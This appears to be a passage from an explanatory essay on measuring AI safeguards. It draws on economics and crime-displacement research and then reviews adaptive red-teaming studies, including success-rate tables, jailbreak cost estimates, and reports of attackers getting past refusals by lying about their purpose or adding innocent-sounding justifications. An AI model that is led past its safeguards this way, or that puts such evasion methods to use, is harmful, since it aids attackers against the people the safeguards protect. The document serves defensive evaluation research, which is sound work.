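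Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, used a simulated economy to explain how the critique could be right in theory and so hard to find in data. The critique holds by construction in this economy, because people look ahead, know the central bank's rule and adjust as soon as it changes. Each sample covers 30 years under one rule and 30 under another, and the rules differ by roughly as much as researchers think the Federal Reserve's did before and after 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied the Chow test, a standard check for whether coefficients differ between two periods.

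The test gives a false alarm in about 5% of samples when nothing has changed. When people were forward-looking and the rule really did change, it detected a break in a median of 6% of samples, and in no case more than 16%. The coefficients also moved little, so the test's weakness only partly explains the low detection rate. Rudebusch says a relationship may look stable because the policy change is small or because behavior depends only weakly on policy. Both matter for safeguards. A filter that cuts a popular technique's success rate to 5% is a large change for the people using it, and they have a direct reason to care.

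Other economists replied that the tests were too weak to be conclusive. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried the super exogeneity test on a simulated economy and concluded that it cannot detect the critique's effects in small samples. This weakens much of Ericsson and Irons's evidence. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found a related fault in the Chow test, which assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the change. In their model, the policy shift around 1980 also made the economy less volatile, so the errors shrank and the test lost most of its power.

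Lubik and Surico simulated a shift of that kind and counted how often each test detected it. The standard test detected it in 3% of samples for the output equation and 9% for the inflation equation. A version that allowed for the change in the errors detected it in 17% and 45%. On real American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in either equation, and the corrected test found a break in both. Part of the disagreement with Rudebusch is about how large the policy change was. Rudebusch had adjusted the early rules to keep the simulated economy stable, whereas Lubik and Surico treated the move out of an unstable regime as the main change. When they simulated a milder shift, even the corrected test detected it in only 16% and 23% of samples.

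Policy changes that people expect are a weak test for another reason. Rudebusch mentions an objection, associated with the economist Christopher Sims, that a switch between policies is not a real change of regime if people had already assigned probabilities to those policies. They have allowed for the switch, so their behavior may stay the same. Similarly, attackers who expect a developer to update its filters every month may keep a few techniques in reserve. Their mix of attacks could then look stable through a dozen routine updates and still shift when the developer introduces something they had not prepared for, such as identity checks.

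Failing to find a break is therefore weak evidence that people didn't respond. Developers have more data than macroeconomists, who get only four observations a year. With thousands of requests a day, a developer can quickly see whether the mix of attacks has changed, though it still has to work out why.

### Hijackers, fraudsters and car thieves

Security measures are a closer comparison to AI safeguards, because the people responding to them want to get past them. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model tracks several types of attack together and estimates how each changed when a policy began, so it can show whether a measure aimed at hijackings also affected kidnappings. The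 detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers barricaded themselves in with hostages. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders says that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one kind of attack requires more resources, they substitute a similar one.

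A review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport screening. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice catalogue of crime-prevention research, the review found that screening led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. A forecast that ignored displacement would have predicted six fewer attacks. The reviewers found no statistically significant change in all attacks combined. Taken literally, the numbers imply that other attacks replaced every hijacking prevented, but they are less certain than five studies might suggest. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they largely describe one historical episode.

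Counting attacks also treats a hijacking and a kidnapping as equally bad. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that kidnappings caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the metal detectors may have increased the harm in some instances. They also show that hijackings dropped steeply in 1973, while other hostage-taking rose over the next three years. Hijackings increased again between 1978 and 1981, because hijackers had found ways to threaten a crew that the detectors could not catch. An evaluation in 1977 would have captured the shift to other hostage-taking but not the hijackers' new methods. Attackers also shifted targets after the United States fortified its embassies in 1976 and 1985, striking less often on embassy grounds and more often at diplomats elsewhere.

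Card fraud in Britain shows the same pattern. Between 2003 and 2006, British banks replaced signatures with a chip and a PIN, which made a stolen card much harder to use in a shop. According to APACS, then the payment industry's trade body, losses on cards that were lost, stolen or intercepted in the post fell from £187 million in 2004 to £64 million in 2008. Total losses still rose from £505 million to £610 million over the same period. They would have fallen to about £382 million if all other fraud had stayed at its 2004 level. Fraud by internet, phone and mail order, which does not use the chip, rose from £151 million to £328 million. Losses on counterfeit cards fell at first and then rose above their old level, largely because criminals used copied cards in countries that still relied on the magnetic stripe.

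Part of that increase came from the rapid growth of online shopping, which would have brought more fraud even without displacement. By 2010 total losses had fallen to £365 million, after more countries adopted chips and banks tightened their online checks. The forecast of lower losses was therefore badly wrong for several years before it came true.

Car thieves reacted quite differently to Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets the police find it after a theft. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) compared American cities where Lojack became available at different times. Thefts fell sharply in central cities, by roughly one a year for every three transmitters installed, and more modestly in the rest of the state. If thieves had carried on as before, the police would have recovered more cars but the number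 of thefts would have stayed the same. Other crimes did not change appreciably.

The thieves' response made Lojack more effective than a static forecast would have predicted. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has a transmitter, so thieves can't avoid the protected cars, and every car becomes a riskier target. With chip cards, by contrast, everybody knew that the chip didn't protect purchases made over the phone. Most AI safeguards are more like the chip, because a refusal shows the attacker which request failed. Account monitoring that results in a ban some time later is closer to the hidden transmitter, since the user doesn't know which request led to the ban.

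These cases are famous partly because the effects were so large. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) gives a better idea of what is typical. It reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime beyond the original target. Crime was displaced in 26% of them and fell in 27%, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement to nearby areas with the original reduction in crime. Where crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

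On this evidence, full displacement is unusual, and a developer who assumed that every blocked attacker would come back with another method would usually be too pessimistic. But evaluators looked most often for crime that had moved to nearby streets, which is easier to measure than a switch to another type of crime or a later date. Switching is also easier for someone refused by an AI model, who can open a competitor's model in another browser tab, than for a burglar who has to travel to an unfamiliar neighborhood.

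### People who attack AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems often assume very capable attackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers are usually much cruder. The title refers to academic attacks that use a model's internal workings to calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. In the few recorded security failures they cite, attackers instead guessed or followed a rough rule of thumb. Even red teams often got in through weaknesses unrelated to machine learning.

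The reasons are largely economic. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that for a criminal business, the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a recognizable trace, not optimizing an input to fool a detector. Berlin also asked why a defender should prioritize such attacks when plenty of more common ones already got through. By the same reasoning, an attacker has no reason to pay for a sophisticated method while a simple one works.

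How much attackers change also depends on the feedback they get. The paper describes Facebook's defenses against spam, in which the machine-learning model is one component of a larger system that spammers can't observe. Spammers may not find out whether, when or why the system acted on a post, so adapting to the filter is slow and uncertain. Academic work had paid little attention to such conditions. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defenses that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks.

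Crude attackers can still adapt, because how sophisticated attackers are and how readily they switch techniques are separate questions. Someone who spent months developing a technique has a reason to stay with it, while someone who copied one from a forum can copy another just as easily. The paper's case studies also concern detectors of spam, phishing pages and malware, not chatbots. A chatbot answers immediately, which gives its attackers feedback that Facebook's spammers lack. A jailbreak is also often only text, so one skilled person can write it and thousands can reuse it.

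Since 2025 developers have published more about the misuse they catch, and their reports include examples of attackers giving up and of attackers switching approach. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, describes how state-backed hackers used Google's Gemini models. The group saw only a handful of attempts to get around the safeguards, most of them with jailbreaks copied from public sources, and they failed. One user left the session after Gemini refused a request and did not try again. In November 2025 the same group reported on a user linked to China who, after a refusal, added a sentence or two giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request and got help. The user then gave the same reason when asking for help with other tasks.

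Anthropic reported a more serious case that month. It attributed an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said its Claude model had carried out most of the work. The operators got past the safeguards largely by lying about who they were and what the work was for, and they relied mostly on standard hacking tools. This fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, since even a well-funded group used an easy method when it was good enough. It also means the methods such a group has used so far are weak evidence of what it could do if the easy ones stopped working.

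Terrorist groups have generally preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to obtain, so they are less likely to put much effort into breaking a well-defended model. They can still use AI, because people have removed the refusals from many open-weight models and put the results online for anyone to download. A group with suitable hardware can run one of these and avoid the safeguard without a jailbreak.

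None of these reports gives the share of attackers who switch when a safeguard changes, which developers need to make a forecast. Developers choose which cases to publish and learn only about the users they catch. They rarely say how many people tried something similar and gave up. After banning an account, they usually can't tell whether the person behind it stopped, opened another account or moved to a rival's model.

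### When a historical estimate is likely to hold

Old attack data are most reliable when the safeguard changes only slightly. Suppose the developer in the example has a log from the 95/20 filter and raises the blocking rate for B from 20% to 25%. Replaying the log gives a forecast of 43.5%, and the cost model, which lets attackers respond, gives 41.4%. The forecasts differ by about two percentage points, compared with more than eight when the developer raised the rate to 60%. This parallels Rudebusch's finding that small policy changes leave old relationships more or less intact. However, several small updates can add up to a large change, so the log has to be recent.

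Switching can also be too much trouble for most attackers. If the extra trouble of using B in the example ranged from 0 to 300 instead of 0 to 150, only a quarter of the A users would switch, and the success rate against the first filter would be 29.4%. The second filter's rate would be 30%, so the first filter, which looked better on the old log, would still be slightly better. The amount of switching depends on how much trouble it is for the typical attacker, which can drop sharply when somebody publishes a working method or sells one as a service. The effort needed to break a safeguard also varies greatly from one model to another, so an estimate of switching for one product may not apply to the next.

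How much attackers change also depends on how many substitutes they have. Hijackers had several other ways to take hostages, and card thieves could move online, but car thieves in a city with Lojack could not tell which cars were safe to steal. For people who attack an AI model, the substitutes include other companies' models. If only one model can do something harmful, people who want that help will either attack that model or give up.

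Finally, an estimate can hold for a while because attackers are slow to learn. If 5% of the remaining response in the example happens each month, instead of half, the success rate is 14.2% after one month and 21.4% after six. The original forecast of 12.5% is therefore usable for a few weeks and then gets steadily worse. Attackers learn more slowly when they get little feedback and don't talk to each other. A developer can reduce the feedback but has less control over what attackers tell each other. It also can't assume that a quiet period means the learning is over, since hijackers took about five years to find a way around the metal detector.

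## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defense

Before release, a developer can hire people or run programs to look for ways around a safeguard, instead of waiting for attackers to find them. This is called adaptive testing. It doesn't require a forecast of how many attackers will switch methods, because the testers switch methods themselves.

The tester learns how the safeguard works and only then chooses an attack. Each attempt produces some feedback, such as the model's answer or a notice that a filter blocked it, and the tester uses this to revise the attack. The tester stops after a success, or when a stated budget of time, money or attempts runs out. If $A_i$ is the set of attacks that the tester tries for harmful goal $i$, and $J_i(a)$ is 1 if attack $a$ achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, then

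$$\text{adaptive success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A_i} J_i(a).$$

The maximum is 1 if at least one attempt worked. In a static test, $A_i$ is the same for every safeguard, but here it depends on the safeguard and on what the tester learns during the test.

In the earlier example, one filter blocked 95% of technique A and 20% of technique B, and the other blocked 70% of each. An adaptive tester with one attempt per goal would use B against the 95/20 filter and report an attack success rate of 80%, compared with 30% against the 70/70 filter. In the cost model, this tester is an attacker who can switch techniques for free, which real attackers can't do. If few of the A users switch, the 95/20 filter is better, and a developer who relied on the adaptive test would choose the wrong filter.

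### Why the tester gets to know the defense

The rule that testers should know the defense comes from cryptography. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to systems of all kinds. For example, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) assume an attacker who knows an AI system's prompt templates and the tools it can use. Designs leak, and attackers can work out a good deal by probing, so a test result that relies on the attacker's ignorance holds only until the attacker learns how the defense works.

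Machine-learning researchers learned the value of adaptive tests from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting such pictures. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defenses that did well against fixed attacks failed against attacks designed with the defense in mind. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses in 2020. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that those thirteen had already been through adaptive evaluation, so the earlier testers knew what kind of test to run but still missed attacks that outsiders found.

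Such tests are harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attacker trying to fool an image classifier could change each pixel only by a small fixed amount. Success meant a wrong label, and programs that needed little computation reliably found the worst case. An attack on a language model can be any text, and whether it succeeded is often a matter of judgment. Automated attacks on language models have therefore been less reliable, and people have often done better.

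### Twelve defenses retested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations applied adaptive testing to 12 recent defenses for language models. Two mainly guard against jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

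Three of the defenses change the prompt to keep the model on its task, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen for attacks, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The researchers used gradient methods, which calculate promising edits from a model's internal workings; reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to attack; automated search, in which a model keeps rewriting the best attempts so far; and human attackers. For each defense, they picked a method they expected to work well.

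Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Automated search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Against two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Attacks on the jailbreak defenses were tested with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler also reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that they needed only three changes to an attack from the defense's original evaluation.

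Those are the most extreme comparisons. The table shows fuller results for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, on 80 test cases from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. The static attack is AgentDojo's fixed template, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per case.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
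|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a static test couldn't have distinguished these systems. In the adaptive test, some defenses helped that model and others didn't. PIGuard was the most effective defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

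Nasr and colleagues warn against using their scores to rank the defenses. They followed each defense's original test procedure, so the 12 results come from four benchmarks. The Protect AI row in the table leaves out some attack goals that were impossible to achieve with that detector in place. They also left out defenses that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because most of the attacks in their scenarios could not succeed against those defenses.

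More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together in 100%. The contestants' figure combines the attempts of up to several hundred people, while the search's figure comes from a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

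### Adaptive tests from 2026

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses against prompt injection, including the kinds that Nasr and colleagues had left out. Their program, AutoDojo, gets six rounds of revision per target and receives only the success rate of each attempt. These are some of the results for an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model.

| Defense | What it does | Static | Adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed |
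|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits the agent's actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | Plans first, then tracks where data came from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard looked better than Progent against the static attack but was much worse against the adaptive one. This is the same reversal as in the two-filter example, but with real defenses. CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with it in place.

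Without a defense, the adaptive rate is lower than the static one because AutoDojo has to submit a newly written attack, even if an old one works better. A real attacker could use the old one, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide.

Progent and CaMeL held up because they control what an agent does, regardless of what it has read. This approach is hard to apply to safeguards against misuse, because the harm is often in the answer itself and the person asking for it is the user the system normally serves.

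The gap between static and adaptive results also varies between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack on each of several defenses with the most successful adaptive attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average success rate across the defenses was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 points.

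OpenAI has trained a model to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, where it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. They note that people may still come up with kinds of attack that the model would miss. But by July 2026, at least on this task, humans no longer had the lead that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025.

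Against GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues say this figure overstates what real attackers would achieve, because the test left out the protections that surround the model in a product. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test could miss weaknesses that GPT-Red is bad at finding, and the figure could be too low. On several sets of attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the set. OpenAI had chosen these attacks partly because they had worked before, which makes them unusually hard to resist. OpenAI also ran a static test by replaying the contestants' original attacks, and none worked.

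### What a success or a failure establishes

If the grading is right, a successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, but a failed search does not prove that it has none. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do for a defense is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The set $A_i$ contains only the attacks the tester thought of, so the adaptive success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve.

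How reassuring a failed search is depends on how often the search finds weaknesses that exist. The contest gives a rough measure. People showed that all 29 scenarios had a weakness, and the program found one in 69% of them, so it missed 31%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a weakness of this kind. After one failed run, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.31}{0.5 \times 0.31 + 0.5} \approx 24\%.$$

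Attackers broke all 12 defenses, so it may be more sensible for a developer to start by thinking a weakness 90% likely. That developer should still think a weakness 74% likely after the test finds none. As with the economists' tests for a break in the data, a negative result from a weak test is little evidence that there is nothing to find.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested the defense Progent on a small open-weight model, where it cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They rightly say this result is consistent with out-of-band defenses being harder for adaptive attackers to beat, but doesn't establish it, because they tried only one template and no automated optimization.

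An adaptive success rate also doesn't predict harm, because it measures what a strong attacker can do, and many real attackers use crude methods and give up early. In the contest, 11.1% of submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defense, and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. MELON counts as broken because someone got past it, but it made success about 28 times rarer. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, MELON didn't reduce the success rate, which was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. These rates are rough because contestants varied widely in skill and often kept submitting after a success to win prizes for shorter attacks.

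A strong attacker's result can still be relevant to less skilled attackers. If the tester finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who gets a copy can do what the tester did.

### Choices that change the result

Both sets of tests included PIGuard, and the static attack almost never succeeded against it in either. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, and AutoDojo's in 0.8% to 28%. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries and gave the attacking program PIGuard's suspicion scores. Neither result means much without those details, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

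Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defense works. On Llama 3.3 70B, automated search succeeded against the MELON defense in 76% of cases without any information about it, and in 95% with full knowledge of the paper and the code. Keeping the design secret would therefore have lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, which is a useful reduction but far from a sufficient one.

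Access to a model's internal workings doesn't guarantee a stronger test. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient method, which needs that access, with a search method that uses only the model's responses to queries. On Qwen3-4B, the search method succeeded in 45.2% of cases and the gradient method in 24.1%. Access to the right model mattered more, since attacks developed on small open-weight models did not carry over to GPT-5. More capable attacking models wrote better attacks, but some models with safety training refused to write any.

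More feedback can make an attack less effective. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo the reason each attempt had failed and its score from the PIGuard filter, the success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The program optimized for getting past the filter and produced text that the agent ignored.

A larger attack budget usually raises the success rate, but the size of the increase depends on the target. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard rose only from 26.0% with two rounds to 30.8% with twelve. The increase was much larger in a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that Narisetty and colleagues cite, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some targets were probably much harder to break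 than others. A developer who published only the one-attempt figure would make the model look much safer than one who published only the hundred-attempt figure.

The stopping rule also affects what the rate means. Some testers count a goal as achieved if any attempt works, while others use their budget to develop one attack and then try it once. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should keep these two kinds of result separate. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may succeed in a laboratory, but a company can notice and block hundreds of nearly identical requests.

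### Grading errors and noise

Software can check whether an agent in AgentDojo sent the email or moved the money, but in a test of misuse, a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Some attacks fool the judge as well as the model. A developer whose output filter resembles the judge will get a nearly perfect score, because the filter removes the answers the judge would have marked as harmful. Human judges also make mistakes, since someone without expertise may not be able to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

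Adaptive testing makes these errors worse because an automated attacker looks for whatever earns a high score. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, one of the training defenses, the attacking program found a way to score well that didn't measure the defense's strength, so they checked the successful attacks by hand.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to err. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes are independent. A tester who makes 200 failed attempts at a goal has an 87% chance of recording at least one false success. Beyer and colleagues recommend that testers account for the judge's error rate when they make many attempts, and check apparent successes by hand where possible.

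They also measured how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 attacks out of 150 succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 58%. When they ran one attack on one model with slightly different but reasonable settings, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They also compared two popular judges on more than five million answers, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Rando and colleagues observe that developers of closed models also update them without notice, so a repeated test may measure a different system.

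Noise like this can't explain a rise from 2% to 96%, and Beyer and colleagues accept that small datasets are good enough when an effect is large. Noise matters more when a developer compares two similar safeguards, or one safeguard before and after an update. It also matters for AutoDojo's results on budget and feedback. Ma and colleagues ran each setting once on 389 attack cases, so each rate has a margin of error of at least four percentage points. Part of the difference between settings may therefore be chance, and the researchers say they don't treat small differences as findings.

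### Are the attackers too strong?

Few real attackers have a cluster of GPUs, the defense's source code and several hundred attempts. Ma and colleagues object on similar grounds that Nasr and colleagues show whether someone can break a defense in principle, whereas AutoDojo's attacker is more realistic. But even this weaker attacker beat several of the defenses far more often than the static attack did.

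Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether the defenses work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume a capable attacker so that the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the limits of a particular attacker. A defense can still be secure because breaking it would take too much computation, as with modern encryption, but Nasr and colleagues would not say this of a defense that a cluster of ordinary GPUs could overcome in 24 hours.

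Many of their attacks also needed much less than the full budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defense. A person could make that many attempts in an afternoon, though the attempts might be less effective.

The reply is convincing when developers claim that a defense is robust. It is less convincing for safeguards against misuse, which can prevent a lot of harm without being unbreakable. If getting past a safeguard takes a day on a GPU cluster, most people who send harmful requests won't do it. But the adaptive success rate could be 100% whether the attack took a day or ten minutes, so developers also have to measure how much time and money the attack required.

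## Measuring what it costs to break a safeguard

An attack success rate taken from a log depends on which techniques attackers were using when the developer collected the log. Evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get past a safeguard. It describes the safeguard and doesn't depend on which techniques were in use, so it should change less than the success rate when a new safeguard pushes attackers from one technique to another.

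Suppose each attempt with technique $a$ costs $c_a$ and succeeds with probability $p_a$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. An attacker who keeps using $a$ then needs $1/p_a$ attempts on average, and the evasion cost is the price of the cheapest route:

$$\text{evasion cost} = \min_a \frac{c_a}{p_a}.$$

In the example with two filters, suppose an attempt takes one minute with A and four minutes with B. Against the 95/20 filter, a success takes 20 minutes on average with A and 5 with B, so the evasion cost is 5 minutes. Against the 70/70 filter, a success takes 3.3 minutes with A and 13.3 with B, so the evasion cost is 3.3 minutes. These figures don't depend on how many attackers use B, but they do depend on how long B takes. If someone automates B so that an attempt takes less than 2.7 minutes, the 70/70 filter will take longer to break than the 95/20 filter. A developer who measures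 evasion cost no longer has to predict how many attackers will switch, but does have to know how long each technique takes and whether that will change.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break the safeguards of four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and built a toolkit that combines them automatically. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

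It tried them on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, it first tested each combination on 8 requests per domain and dropped those that failed on more than half. It dropped more after a second round of 24 requests and tested only the remaining combinations on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

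| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if any exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if any exists |

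*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain tested. That overstates the result, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in just one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

The result for biology may partly reflect the grading. An answer counted as a success only if three automated judges all passed it. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, this rule missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every technique's successes, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The 33% comes from only 60 answers, and ten expert-guided combinations did clear the bar in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the counts in the table are probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge,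 so the estimated costs are probably too high.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. To meet it, a model must withstand these popular techniques and any combination of them that an attacker could readily discover. Other developers already use, and have publicly described, defenses that meet the standard, so FAR.AI regards a failure as proof that a model's safeguards are behind the state of the art.

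Passing proves much less, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which would have been too expensive to run across so many combinations. The leaderboard's prices therefore cover only static attacks. A determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. Three 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour would cost $12,000, less than the $14,000 in the table.

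### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on testing each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. They imply total bills of roughly $3,700 and $5,000. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to someone who does that:

$$\text{cost} = \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{redundancy}.$$

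This attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and continues only if it works on at least half. Confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts, including the first 8, which is enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, and 2% are universal. Each combination takes an average of $8 + 0.1 \times 95 = 17.5$ attempts, and the attacker needs to test 50 on average to find a universal one, for a total of 875 attempts, or 87.50 dollars.

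The redundancy factor corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working combinations may all be versions of one idea, in which case an attacker who misses that idea misses all ten. If the factor is 2, the cost in the example doubles to 175 dollars.

The two methods can give very different results. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the average cost per jailbreak found was $24, while the estimated cost to an attacker who stops at the first one was $206. Cyber was the model's weakest domain by the average, but by the other estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains where random search found anything. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

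The team could not calculate an average cost per jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it found no jailbreaks. It instead used the rule that Kaur applied to 520 attempts without a success. Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks. Someone drawing combinations at random would therefore have to test more than 333 on average, and the team converts this lower bound to about $14,200.

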